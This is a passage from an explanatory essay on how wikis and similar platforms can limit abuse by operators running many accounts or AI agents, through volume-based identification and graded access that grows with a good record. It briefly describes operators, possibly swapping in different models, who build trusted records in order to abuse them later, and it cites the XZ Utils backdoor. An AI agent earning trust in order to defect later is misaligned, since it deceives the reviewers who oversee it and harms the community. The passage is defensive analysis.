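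Requiring identification is easiest to justify for operators that send a lot of traffic. They can cause the most harm and can comply most easily, and most people who need anonymity make only a few edits or requests. Email has a similar threshold of about 5,000 messages a day. But a volume threshold gives large operators a reason to split their traffic among many names, so it has to be combined with some other limit.

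### Rights that grow with a record

Graded access is a compromise between letting everyone in and requiring identification from the start. A new account has few rights and gains more as it builds up a good record. On a wiki, a newcomer's edits might wait for approval. After 30 accepted edits, the account could make two edits a day without review, and later ten. Only long-standing members could delete pages. Nobody has to give a real name or find a sponsor, but even good newcomers have to wait for full access.

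When identities are free, one operator can open many accounts, so the wiki has to check newcomers' edits. Its reviewers may have time for only 50 a day. If 1,000 agents and 20 people each submit one edit and the reviewers choose at random, each person has about a 5% chance of getting a review that day.

The wiki could set aside 30 of those 50 reviews for people who have a sponsor or proof of personhood. If the 20 people all had one or the other, each would get a review the same day. Anonymous newcomers would share the other 20 reviews, which would be slow during a flood of agents but adequate at other times. Identification would speed up a review but not be required for one.

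An operator can also build up good records in order to abuse them later. This is less of a problem if newcomers earn their rights through useful work. With the values used above and four minutes per check, 30 good edits give the wiki a net benefit of 180 minutes. If the account then starts making bad edits that each do 40 minutes of damage, but can make only two a day and is blocked within two days, it does 160 minutes of damage. The wiki still gains 20 minutes per account, even if the operator does this with every account it owns.

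That result holds only if the early edits are useful and not merely harmless, somebody notices the bad ones quickly, and reviewers have time to check the good ones. Fifty accounts would need 1,500 reviews to qualify, and reviewers who can handle 20 a day between them would need 75 days to do those reviews and nothing else. The wiki should also keep checking a sample of a trusted account's edits, because the operator may replace the model behind the account.

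Graded access offers much less protection when one bad action can do more harm than any reasonable number of good contributions could make up for. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux computers. A contributor called Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work for more than two years and becoming a maintainer. A project can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve every release, however long the maintainer has been trusted.
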